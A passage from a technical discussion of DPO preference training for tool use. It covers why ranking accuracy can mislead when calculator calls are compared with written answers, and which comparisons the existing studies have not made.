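In the first worked example of DPO, $c$ was 15 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so response 1 (NC) would become more likely than response 4 (TC) only after the loss fell past 0.31 to 0.20. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

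A low ranking accuracy is less alarming for tool use than it sounds, because it compares individual strings of text. Suppose a model can write out the working for 235 × 48 in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.08%, and can write the calculator call in one way, with a probability of 20%. The model answers without the calculator 80% of the time, but the call is 250 times as likely as any single written answer, so every pair that prefers NC to TC counts as incorrectly ranked. Dividing log-probabilities by length reduces this effect, but a model doesn't generate responses according to that measure.

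A better test than ranking accuracy is to sample from the trained model and count the responses in each category, separately for easy and hard questions. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found another reason not to rely on ranking accuracy. Early in training, it rose along with the share of responses that a judge model preferred, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

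Their experiments used noisy human labels and models that are now old. The studies of tool use measured tool calls and accuracy, so they don't show whether a model trained on category pairs learns to rank new responses by category.

### Comparisons that are missing

None of these studies compares a pairwise loss, a listwise loss and a numeric reward using the same model, responses and category ranking. Zeng and colleagues used both pairs and a reward, but on different models. Yamashita and colleagues compared pairs, a joint loss and reinforcement learning on code, but their ranking did not include cost.

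The tool experiments also don't vary the share of pairs in which a tool call wins. Shen and colleagues did this for length and found a large effect. A developer could do the same for tool use with one set of labelled samples, by training with and without the TC over NW pairs and counting calls on easy and hard questions after each run. None of the tool experiments change the tool cost while keeping the ranking fixed, so the implied costs calculated for equally weighted pairs remain untested.
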